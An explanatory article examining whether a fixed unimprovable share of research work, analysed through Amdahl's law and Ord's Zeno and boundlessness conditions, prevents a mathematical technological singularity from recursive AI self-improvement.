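# Does a fixed improvable share of progress prevent a technological singularity?

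## The claim that advances will come ever faster without limit

The technological singularity is a hypothetical stage in history at which technology, and above all artificial intelligence (AI), improves much faster than ever before. In the strongest version of the idea, progress becomes infinite by a definite date. The argument is that each improvement in technology shortens the wait for the next, so the waits between major steps shrink towards zero. One reply is that better tools may speed up only part of the work behind each step. If the rest always takes as long as it did before, the waits shrink towards that fixed time instead of zero.

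Here, an *advance* is a step in technology large enough to count as major under a stated rule, and an *interval* is the time between one advance and the next. The claim and the reply are both about how intervals change.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the claim its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

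The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. People designed the first such machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. If each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

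This is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which each improvement to a technology, above all AI, helps produce the next. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term very broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). His usage applies whether people do almost all the work or none of it, whether a system rewrites itself or builds a separate successor, and whether the improvements explode or soon die down. A person can therefore accept that recursive self-improvement in this sense is already under way and still deny that a singularity will follow.

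Good thought the first machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, a prediction that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). But Good's famous passage doesn't say how quickly later machines would follow, so a sequence of ever better machines could arrive at one per century.

A nuclear reactor, an example from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), shows how much this omission matters. In the first atomic pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the pile needed them to keep going. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled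 every tenth of a second. The gain per round is the same in both cases, but growth in the second is more than a thousand times faster because each round is shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, meaning the time needed to go once round the feedback loop in which an improved system helps to build its successor.

### Solomonoff's halving series

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put a timescale on this claim. Ord's retelling starts from Moore's law, the long-running tendency of computers to double in speed at regular intervals. Suppose a doubling takes two years and AI systems take over the research that produces it. These systems run on the computers they are improving, so once the computers are twice as fast, the systems do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, the next a quarter, and so on.

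The running total of the intervals is 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.875 years, and so on. Each new interval covers half the time left until four years, so the total never passes four. Any finite number of doublings therefore fits before the end of the fourth year, and computing speed exceeds every finite level by then. When growth in a model passes every finite level before some definite date, it is called a *finite-time singularity*.

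An endless list of times can have a finite sum if the times shrink fast enough. For example, suppose someone cuts two inches off a four-inch strip of paper, then cuts off half of what remains, and keeps going. In principle the cutting never ends, but the pieces together can never be longer than four inches.

The general rule is short. Let the first interval last T, and let each later interval be r times as long as the one before, where r lies between 0 and 1. The total is

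S = T + rT + r²T + r³T + …

Everything after the first term is the same series again, multiplied by r. So S = T + rS, which rearranges to

S = T/(1 − r).

With T at two years and r at one half, S is four years. If each interval is 10 per cent shorter than the last, S is 20 years, and if it is 1 per cent shorter, S is 200 years. Slower shrinking delays the date considerably, but S remains finite as long as the intervals keep shrinking by a constant ratio.

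Shrinking intervals between advances do not guarantee infinitely many advances in a finite time. If the nth interval is 2/n years, the intervals are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, falling towards zero. But the third and fourth add up to more than a year, as do the next four and the next eight, so the total grows past any limit and infinitely many advances would take infinite time. For the total to stay finite, as it does in the halving series, the intervals must approach zero quickly enough, and Ord's paper contains a theorem giving the exact speed required.

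Solomonoff's original calculation, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was more complicated than the retelling. He started from a cost of computing that halved every four years, and estimated that the halving time would itself drop to two years once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. He then let the artificial community grow continuously, at a rate that depended on annual spending. If a year's spending, at starting prices, bought as much capacity as the whole human community of computer scientists, his equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth they took 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

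He did not believe that progress would become infinite, writing that an infinity in science usually shows that the equations stop being valid somewhere before that point. He called infinity "a bit high" and instead expected the scientific community to become at least a hundred times larger within about eleven years.

The series of halving intervals comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. In the essay, computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the machine researchers experience them. The most important premise in this wording is that all the work in each interval speeds up when the computers do. If any of it still takes the same amount of calendar time, the second doubling takes more than one year and the arithmetic above no longer applies.

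Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. The two can also happen together. If each generation of machines were twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would exceed every finite level within four years.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth never produces a singularity, although many accounts of the singularity rely on exponential trends. People often describe any steep curve as exponential. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and take two years to reach 2.

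| Type of growth | Rate of change at level A | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 8 | Years to reach 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, A = 1 + t/2 | constant | 2 | 6 | 14 | 2,046 |
| Exponential, A = 2^(t/2) | proportional to A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Hyperbolic, A = 4/(4 − t) | proportional to A² | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | just under 4 |

Each doubling takes longer than the last under linear growth, the same time under exponential growth, and less time under hyperbolic growth. In this example, the hyperbolic doublings fall on the dates of the halving series. The linear and exponential quantities are finite at every date, but the hyperbolic one is undefined at year four because its formula then divides by zero.

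Moore's law describes exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, an essay for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten counts about 33 doublings over fifty years, one every eighteen months. That is roughly a ten-billion-fold increase, but it brought a singularity no closer because the doubling time didn't shrink. A literal singularity requires doubling times that fall to zero. Felten sees no theoretical reason to expect that, and he notes that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially.

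The last remark is too strong. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that human population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, later by 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 per cent. Exponential growth has a constant rate, but the population's growth rate rose a thousandfold.

The best-known hyperbola also comes from population growth. *Doomsday*, a 1960 article by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, extended the growth of the previous two millennia and found that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction failed. When the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve with data up to 2023 in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, he still found a hyperbolic stretch, which began around 1700 and points to infinity in 2030. A hyperbola can describe centuries of real growth, but it is certain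 to fail before the date when it reaches infinity. It is therefore useful to know what ends the hyperbolic growth and how long before that date it does so.

### Three uses of the word "singularity"

In mathematics, "singularity" here means a finite-time singularity, which Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) defines as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Hutter reserves "explosion" for a rapid but finite rise. Hardly anyone predicts that infinite change will actually happen. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably forbid it, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes in it. Even Ray Kurzweil, whose books and lists of accelerating milestones did most to popularise the word, found it hard to see how "infinite knowledge" could come from a finite world, as Ord notes. Researchers keep such models because they may fit well for a long time before they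 fail.

A second use of "singularity" refers to a period of very fast but finite change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers about the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave a probability of between 41 and 60 per cent that the argument is broadly correct.

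Public usage is looser. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). His later statement moved the singularity from the present back into the future, which is possible for a vague threshold of rapid change but not for a date at which a curve goes to infinity. Sanders remarks that nobody has agreed on how to measure the singularity.

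Vinge meant something different, a point past which prediction fails. *The Coming Technological Singularity* says that "our models must be discarded" at this point because minds greater than ours are then driving events. Speed is secondary in this sense, since one superhuman machine could defeat human forecasts even if its successor took fifty years to arrive. The second and third uses can even conflict, as Yudkowsky argued in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Someone who extends a smooth curve of progress to the year 2099 is making the kind of forecast that the strong form of Vinge's thesis rules out.

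The argument that some work resists speeding up is directed against the mathematical singularity. If the intervals between advances have a positive minimum, they cannot keep halving forever, and only finitely many fit before any given date. The argument has almost no force against Vinge's claim, because it concerns how often advances come and not whether anyone can foresee them.

How much a minimum interval between advances limits very fast change depends on the length of that interval. If advances now come every two years, a one-year minimum would let them become at most twice as frequent, far short of the tenfold acceleration in the survey question. A one-day minimum would let them become more than seven hundred times as frequent. Both minimums rule out infinitely frequent advances, but only the one-year minimum would reassure anybody. Ord makes a similar point that even a tenfold speed-up,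 without a singularity, would fit a decade of progress into each year, which he thinks could be dangerous.

The size of the minimum interval matters as much as its existence, and both depend on what happens during an interval. In Solomonoff's series, as Ord retells it, the entire interval starts at two years and halves each time. But Ord notes that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of faster chips, especially when it needs a new manufacturing method. If six months of the original two years are spent building and testing the hardware, and faster researchers cannot shorten that work, then no interval can be shorter than six months.

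## The model with a fixed improvable share

In the chip example, the first interval consists of six months of hardware work and eighteen months of work that faster computers speed up. After one doubling of computing speed, those eighteen months shrink to nine and the interval lasts fifteen months. After two doublings, it lasts ten and a half months. After ten, the work that computers speed up takes about half a day, and the six months of hardware work fill almost the entire interval.

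A simple model puts this in general form. Call the length of the first interval T₀. Earlier advances can speed up a share p of the work in it, the *improvable share*. The rest is the *residue*, which they cannot speed up and which takes (1 − p)T₀. Each advance multiplies the time for the improvable work by a factor r, which lies between 0 and 1. After n advances that work takes p·rⁿ·T₀, so the next interval lasts

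Tₙ = T₀[(1 − p) + p·rⁿ].

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the interval shrinks towards (1 − p)T₀ but never falls below it. This length is the *floor*.

Suppose the first interval lasts ten years (T₀ = 10), four fifths of its work is improvable (p = 0.8), and each advance halves the time the improvable work takes (r = 0.5). The floor is then two years.

| Advances so far | Residue (years) | Improvable work (years) | Interval (years) | Residue as a share of the interval |
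|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 89% |

The improvable work halves each time, but the whole interval shrinks by 40 per cent at first, then by a third, a quarter, a sixth and a tenth. The acceleration fades as the part that cannot be improved takes up a larger share of each interval.

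If all the work were improvable, p would be 1 and the intervals would be 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on. This is Solomonoff's halving series with a longer first interval, and its infinitely many advances fit into 20 years. With p at 0.8, only three advances fit into the same 20 years. The first hundred take 216 years, of which 200 are residue.

The outcome changes abruptly at p = 1, although the early intervals hardly differ. With p at 0.99, the first five intervals are 10, 5.05, 2.58, 1.34 and 0.72 years, compared with 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63 years when p is 1. After nearly twenty years, the two timelines differ by less than four months. Soon afterwards, the number of advances goes to infinity if p is 1, while at 0.99 the pace settles at about one advance every five weeks.

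The formula adds the two times, so it applies when the residue and the improvable work are done one after the other. If people can do both at once, the interval is only as long as the longer of the two. The intervals in the example are then 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2 years. The floor is still 2 years, but the intervals reach it after two advances instead of only approaching it.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. In the 1960s some engineers thought that single processors had reached their limits and that computers should instead divide work among many connected processors. Amdahl (1967) argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* that part of the work was hard to divide. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, such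 as managing data, and these seemed to have to run one after another. He thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve this overhead, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

The paper contains no equations, but the derivation is short. Suppose a job takes one hour, and extra processors do a share p of it s times as fast. The job now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so the speed-up is

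S = 1/[(1 − p) + p/s].

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S rises towards 1/(1 − p). If housekeeping still takes 20 per cent of the job, p is 0.8 and the speed-up cannot exceed fivefold, the lower of Amdahl's two figures.

To get the model of advances, set s = 1/rⁿ, the speed-up of the improvable work after n advances. Then p/s equals p·rⁿ, and dividing T₀ by S gives the formula for Tₙ. Intervals of 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 years correspond to overall speed-ups of 1.67, 2.5, 3.33 and 4, and the two-year floor corresponds to the fivefold limit.

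The arithmetic applies to research, but Amdahl's reason for the limit does not apply so easily. More processors could not speed up housekeeping, because its steps had to follow one another. A faster processor would still have sped it up, and Amdahl himself concluded that effort on parallel machines was wasted unless sequential speeds rose by nearly as much. In Solomonoff's series, the artificial researchers get faster. A million researchers may be no quicker than one at a long chain of reasoning, but a researcher who thinks twice as fast finishes it in half the time. So work counts as residue in an argument against the singularity only if it takes the same time regardless of how many researchers there are and how fast they think.

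In his essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, a doubling of chip speed that normally took eighteen months would take about seventeen. At one doubling every eighteen months, those computers would be about a hundred times as fast. His guess therefore implies an improvable share of about 6 per cent, so even infinitely fast computers would save the engineers only about a month. He then imagined that the engineers were software running on the chips they made, with robots and sensors that improved at the same rate. The improvable share p is then 1, and the doubling times form another halving series, starting at eighteen months.

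The same essay also shows why the share is hard to treat as a constant. Yudkowsky guessed that using computers ten years out of date would lengthen the engineers' doubling time only to nineteen months. But if the improvable work takes one month on current machines, it would take a hundred months on machines a hundred times slower, and the doubling would take almost ten years. One reader similarly objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link old machines together and spend more on computing. His answer is reasonable, but it implies that people reorganise their work when their tools change, so a share measured with one set of tools may be wrong for another.

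Several writers have applied Amdahl's law to science and to work with AI. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy supposes that AI can address perhaps 90 per cent of what slows pure mathematics and 30 per cent of what slows commercial aviation. The law then limits the speed-up to tenfold in mathematics and about 1.4-fold in aviation. These percentages are guesses, and he accepts that they could change once AI crosses some threshold. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the law to people who direct AI agents, and treats the decisions that an agent cannot predict for itself as the part that doesn't speed up. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman uses the law to argue against a forecast of very fast AI research.

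In all these cases, the limit depends on the small share of research that AI cannot speed up. If that share is 10 per cent, research can become at most 10 times faster. At 1 per cent the limit is 100 times, and at 0.1 per cent it is 1,000 times. Someone who is sure that AI can speed up "nearly all" of research therefore still knows very little about how fast research could become.

The law also limits speed without stopping progress. According to one summary of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, he holds that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. In the model, the bottleneck ends the acceleration, but advances keep arriving at a rate of nearly one per floor for as long as any remain to be made.

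### Earlier objections of the same kind

People had argued long before this that something would hold a singularity back, though most of their arguments don't include a floor. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson posted a set of comments about Vinge's singularity on his web page. In one of them, the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term" and that such terms always exist.

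In physics, a resistive term is the part of an equation that opposes motion, as friction does. Some resistive term will prevent the singularity in any equation for hyperbolic growth, but one that grows too slowly only delays it. Suppose a quantity A starts at 2 and grows at the rate A², which is hyperbolic growth. It reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If the resistance equals A, the growth rate is A² − A, and A still reaches infinity, after 0.69 units. If the resistance equals A³/100, it eventually offsets the growth, and A levels off at 100.

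Benford explained that he meant glitches and failures of power or support, since nothing works perfectly. In *Singularity*, a mailing-list post, Nielsen (1998) objected that a superintelligence might find a way around all the resistive terms, and that interruptions might be temporary anyway. Vinge replied that some barriers that look immutable may be misconceptions. Power cuts are neither permanent nor strong enough to be the kind of obstacle Benford's remark requires.

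In Foresight Institute's *The heavily-loaded takeoff*, J. Storrs Hall argued that returns diminish because people put the first units of any resource to the best use and later units to less valuable ones. His computer could do the raw work of a million machines from around 1980, but it didn't make him a million times as productive. His old text editor had given him at least a tenth of the value of his current one while using about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power.

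Amdahl's law could explain part of Hall's experience, since a faster processor doesn't shorten the time he spends deciding what to write. But diminishing returns don't by themselves imply a limit. If every tenfold increase in computing power doubled a person's output, a machine a million times as powerful would multiply it by only 64, yet output could still grow without end. Hall expected a delay rather than a limit, concluding that the strangest changes would come after the middle of the century.

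The closest earlier version of the model is in a 2009 post to SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. Johnicholas Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, set out six small models and invited other people to answer with countermodels that were just as concrete. In the last of the six, a system has one part that it can modify, with speed m, and one that it cannot, with speed n. Every cycle of work passes through both parts, so a cycle takes 1/n + 1/m, and the speed of the whole system is

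c = 1/(1/n + 1/m).

Each cycle takes 1/n days of work that can't be improved plus 1/m days of work that can. If n is 10, raising m from 10 to 90 raises the overall speed from five cycles a day to nine, but no value of m raises it to ten.

Hines assumed that m rises at a rate proportional to c, so each cycle adds the same quantity to m. Even without the unmodifiable part and the floor it creates, c would equal m and the system's speed would grow only exponentially, so there would be no singularity. A singularity requires a stronger assumption about improvement, such as the constant factor r for each advance.

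### What has to stay fixed

The phrase "a fixed share" is ambiguous, and the argument depends on which meaning is intended. In the example with a two-year floor, the residue stays the same length while the intervals shrink, so its share rises from 20 per cent of the first interval to 89 per cent of the sixth. If its share stayed fixed instead, its length would have to fall along with the interval. People also use similar words for a process in which only a fixed fraction of each improvement reaches the next round. The table compares these cases, assuming that each advance halves the time for whatever it can improve.

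| Interval | All work improvable | Residue always two years | Residue always a fifth of the interval | Four fifths of each gain passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.74 |
| 3rd | 2.5 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.30 |
| 4th | 1.25 | 3 | 2.16 | 1.89 |
| 5th | 0.63 | 2.5 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| 6th | 0.31 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Floor | none | 2 | none | none |
| Total for all intervals | 20 | infinite | 25 | 23.5 |

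The intervals have a floor only if the residue stays at two years rather than at a fixed proportion of the interval. The second interval is the same in both cases, and the third differs by less than five months, so someone who had seen only the first few intervals would find it hard to tell which case was true.

### A residue of fixed length

The floor exists only if every advance requires some work that takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Physical processes are the best candidates. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues that even the smartest physicists would learn nothing new without a particle collider, and that simulations of atoms or cells still need tests that run at the pace of the real thing. Ord expects that training time for each new AI system will stop falling at some finite limit.

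A residue has to be something that takes as long for a fast researcher as for a slow one, such as the growth of a cell culture. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because a hard problem delays the next advance by a certain amount of effort, and earlier advances speed up that effort. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines that chip progress stalls for ten years until somebody makes a hard-won breakthrough. For engineers who run on the chips, those are ten years of their own time. If they think and work a thousand times as fast as people, the stall lasts less than four days.

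The model also works only if advances come one at a time. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) criticises a similar assumption in cyclical theories of progress. A regular rhythm would require society to fully adopt each major innovation before the next one appeared, but in practice many innovations of different sizes overlap. The same criticism applies to this model. If five laboratories each needed two years of testing and staggered their projects, an advance could appear about every five months, even though each took at least two years.

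Overlap lowers the floor on intervals, but it gives only limited support to the case for a singularity. Recursive self-improvement requires each improvement to contribute to the next, and a project cannot build on results that another laboratory is still testing. In the example, each successive improvement therefore still takes two years. A fixed number of laboratories also only divides the floor by a fixed number, so removing the floor would require the number of overlapping projects to grow without limit.

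### A residue in fixed proportion

Now suppose that a fifth of *every* interval resists the next advance, however short the interval has become. The resisting part carries over unchanged and the advance multiplies the rest by r, so

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ[(1 − p) + p·r].

The expression in brackets is the same every time. Call it q. It equals 1 − p(1 − r), which is 0.6 in the example, and so Tₙ = T₀·qⁿ. This is the plain geometric series again, and its total is

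T₀/(1 − q) = T₀/[p(1 − r)] = 10/0.4 = 25 years.

The intervals have no minimum length for any p above zero. If only 1 per cent of each interval were improvable, each interval would be half a per cent shorter than the last, and infinitely many advances would still fit into 2,000 years. A small improvable share delays the singularity in this version of the model but cannot prevent it.

This happens because the work that resists improvement also shrinks, taking 2 years of the first interval, 1.2 of the second and 0.72 of the third. Some of the work that one advance could not speed up has been sped up by the time of the next, so it was never a residue in the strict sense.

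This can happen when each new tool removes the bottleneck that the previous one exposed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a possible case. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by the company's AI model Claude. Human review became a new bottleneck, which the company describes as a signature of Amdahl's law. But Claude now also reviews proposed changes before they are merged, and a retrospective analysis found that its reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site. If later models take over more of the reviewing, human review will have been a temporary bottleneck rather than a share of the work that can never be improved.

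A fixed proportion can also arise because the work that resists improvement scales with the rest. A company might set aside a fifth of every project for management and checking, so shorter projects would have shorter checks. Adoption times may also scale this way. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* argues that the typical delay before a major invention spreads through society is falling as progress accelerates. If so, slow adoption does not set a minimum time for each advance.

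A task that takes a constant share of the time while progress speeds up may therefore be evidence against a floor. Amdahl reported that housekeeping had made up a nearly constant share of executed instructions for about ten years. Computers became much faster in that decade, so the time they needed for a given amount of housekeeping fell too. His limit applied to adding processors, not to progress from one generation of computers to the next. Similarly, if testing has always taken a fifth of research time while research has sped up, then testing has sped up at the same rate. A share that *rises* as intervals shorten, from a fifth to a third to a half, would be evidence for a floor.

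A share can stay constant for decades and then begin to rise. For example, tests may become faster until they reach the natural speed of whatever they are testing. The residue would then have a fixed length, but a much shorter one than one would expect from the early figures.

### A fixed fraction of each gain

In the remaining case all the work can speed up, but some of each improvement gets lost before it helps with the next advance. A laboratory may discover a better method that fails in practice, or that other teams never adopt. Write χ (the Greek letter chi) for the fraction that gets through. If the full gain would multiply the interval by r, the part that gets through multiplies it by r^χ, so

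Tₙ = T₀·r^(χn).

With χ at one half, two advances deliver one halving. With χ at 0.8, as in the table, five advances deliver what four would have delivered without losses. The sixth interval at χ = 0.8 is therefore 0.63 years, the same as the fifth interval in the column where all the work is improvable.

Each interval is r^χ times as long as the one before, and this ratio is below 1 whenever χ is above zero. The intervals therefore still shrink towards zero, and their total is still finite, at T₀/(1 − r^χ). Losing a fifth of each gain moves the date from 20 years to 23.5, and losing nine tenths moves it to 149. Measuring the gain as the proportion of time saved changes the numbers slightly but not the conclusion. A loss of one fifth then gives a ratio of 0.6, the same as when a fifth of each interval cannot be improved.

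Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes such a fraction in a model of AI research, and a separate delay before each gain speeds up research. A fractional loss weakens each step of the feedback loop, but only a minimum loop duration stops the steps from becoming arbitrarily short.

So an organisation that wastes most of its improvements is not evidence for a floor. The loss could prevent a singularity by itself only if χ fell as advances accumulated, so that less of each later gain got through, and a constant χ would not be enough, however small.

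### The premises of the argument

The argument against a singularity works only if the part of progress that can't be improved takes a fixed amount of time, because the other two readings set no minimum time. On this reading, the argument rests on four premises.

1. A residue exists. Every advance requires some work that takes a minimum amount of calendar time, whatever tools earlier advances have provided. One such step is enough to produce a floor, although a very short step produces a very low one.

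2. Nothing can replace the residue. Researchers must be unable to drop the slow step or to swap it for a faster one, for instance by using a simulation instead of a trial. If they could cut the two-year residue by just 10 per cent with each advance, it would last 2, 1.8, 1.62 years and so on. The residues would then add up to 20 years and the improvable work to 16, so all the advances would fit into 36 years.

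3. Each advance speeds up the rest of the work by a constant factor. This premise describes how intervals approach the floor, and the floor itself does not depend on it. An interval cannot be shorter than its residue, however quickly the other work shrinks. But if later advances help less than earlier ones, the intervals may stop falling well above the floor. In the example, if the improvable work never took less than a year, they would level off at three years.

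4. A floor on intervals excludes a singularity. With a two-year floor, for example, no decade can contain more than five advances. This counts advances without asking how large they are.

Existing models of AI cast the most direct doubt on the second premise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI progress feeds back into AI research. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computing, on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. The tasks AI cannot do eventually limit the gains from efficiency alone, much as the residue limits the gains from improvable work. But gains in capability add to the tasks AI can do, so the improvable share p does not stay fixed.

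Liang's model of work with AI agents shows how much can depend on whether such a share stays constant. If a task consists of 5,000 decisions and an agent cannot predict 30 per cent of them, a person has to settle 1,500. If the agent instead learns as it goes, so that the unpredictable share is 1 at the first decision, a half at the second, a third at the third and so on, the person has to settle only about nine. Liang assumes that agents do not learn this way during a task, and says the framework is most likely to fail because of continual learning.

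A residue that keeps shrinking does not guarantee a singularity. If it followed the 2/n pattern described earlier, it would have no floor, but the residues would still add up to an infinite time. The argument's conclusion can therefore be true even if its second premise is false. For a singularity to occur, researchers would have to keep replacing the slow steps fast enough for the total time to stay finite.

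## What a floor on intervals rules out

Even if a floor allows only five advances in a decade, each could double the power of a technology or multiply it by a million, so the number of advances doesn't determine how powerful the technology can become. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out what a floor implies by treating the length of each round of improvement and the gain it brings as separate quantities.

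### Ord's two conditions

Ord describes recursive self-improvement as a series of rounds, each producing a better AI system. Aₙ is capability after n rounds, and Tₙ is the generation time of the nth round. Capability stays level during a round and jumps at the end, so its graph is a staircase. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round the loop, and the volume rises by one step each time.

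A singularity requires the staircase to pass every finite height before some definite date. Ord states two conditions for this.

- The *Zeno condition* is that the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum. Without it, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite total.
- The *boundlessness condition* is that capability passes every finite level if the rounds go on forever. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on fail this condition, because infinitely many of them add up to only 1.

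By Ord's Singularity Theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if both conditions hold. Infinitely many rounds then finish before a definite date, and together they raise capability above every finite level.

A singularity requires both that capability grow past any limit and that the generation times have a finite sum. Suppose the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies capability, A, by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, but there is no singularity because the generation times have an infinite sum. Now suppose the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01, which is slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to capability. The gains shrink every round, but they add up to more than any limit and the generation times have a finite sum, so this process does reach a singularity.

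A floor on generation times always breaks the Zeno condition. If every generation takes at least two years, n generations take at least 2n years, and this total grows without limit. A floor therefore rules out a singularity, however large the gains are.

### What a differential equation leaves out

Many models of AI progress have no rounds. They use a differential equation, which gives the rate of growth at each level of capability. To find out when such a model reaches infinity, one adds up the time it spends at each level. At a growth rate of f(A), a small rise dA takes dA/f(A), so the total time from a starting level A₀ is

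t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

*A Priori Adaptive Numerical Methods for Estimating Blow-up Times of Autonomous ODEs* (Hoel and Meo, 2026) uses the same integral and notes that such blow-ups also appear in models of runaway combustion and of cells clumping together. If A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year, it takes half a year to rise from 1 to 2, a quarter of a year from 2 to 4, and an eighth from 4 to 8. These intervals keep halving and add up to one year, at which point A reaches infinity.

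These times shrink to zero under an implicit assumption that research rounds can become arbitrarily short. The assumption is built into the equation because the growth rate at each moment depends on capability at that same moment, so every gain speeds up the next one without delay.

Suppose instead that researchers must wait a year to use what they have found, so the growth rate changes only once a year. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years. This growth is extremely fast, but capability is finite at every date. With monthly or daily rounds, capability would grow even faster but would still be finite at every date.

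Ord explains the difference with the gradient of the curve, its rise divided by its run. Growth of twelve units a year could mean a gain of twelve units once a year or one unit each month. A differential equation gives only the ratio, so it can't distinguish these cases. But a singularity requires the curve to become infinitely steep within a finite time, and a staircase can do that only if its steps narrow fast enough, no matter how tall they get.

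Mathematicians meet the same problem when they solve such equations on a computer, which has to work in steps. With equal steps, the calculation would never reach infinity, so *The Fujita exponent for finite difference approximations* (2024) shortens the steps as the quantity grows. For a growth rate of A², each step can last 1/A years. If A starts at 1, the first step lasts a year and doubles A, the second lasts half a year and doubles it again, and the third lasts a quarter of a year. These are the halving intervals of Solomonoff's series, and they add up to two years, when the calculation reaches infinity.

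Another model of the loop keeps the differential equation but adds a delay, so that growth today depends on capability one generation time ago. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) describes a method for such equations that shows why a fixed delay prevents a singularity. With a delay of one year, growth during the first year depends only on earlier values, which are known and finite, so capability stays finite throughout that year. The first year's values then determine growth in the second year, so capability stays finite in that year too, and likewise in every later year.

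This proof works only if all the growth depends on past capability. If some gains fed back immediately, they could produce a singularity whatever the delay on the others. A floor must therefore apply to every feedback loop that could sustain growth.

Ord notes that these loops differ enormously in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and designing a better way to train AI could take months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and organises its work, in seconds. He expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. If he is wrong, the floor could be only seconds long. It would still rule out a singularity, but it would not prevent anything else that people fear from one.

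### Intervals that fall to zero without a singularity

A floor on intervals is enough to prevent a singularity, but it isn't necessary. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on eventually fall below any floor, yet they still take infinite time in total. About 12,000 of these rounds finish in the first ten years and about 270 million in the first twenty. If each one doubled capability, the number of doublings would grow exponentially, so capability would grow doubly exponentially but remain finite at every date.

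A slight difference in how quickly the rounds shorten can determine whether there is a singularity. If the nth round lasts 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, but if it lasts 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years. The first million rounds take 14.4 years in the first case and 13.5 years in the second, so even a very long record would barely distinguish a process with a singularity from one without.

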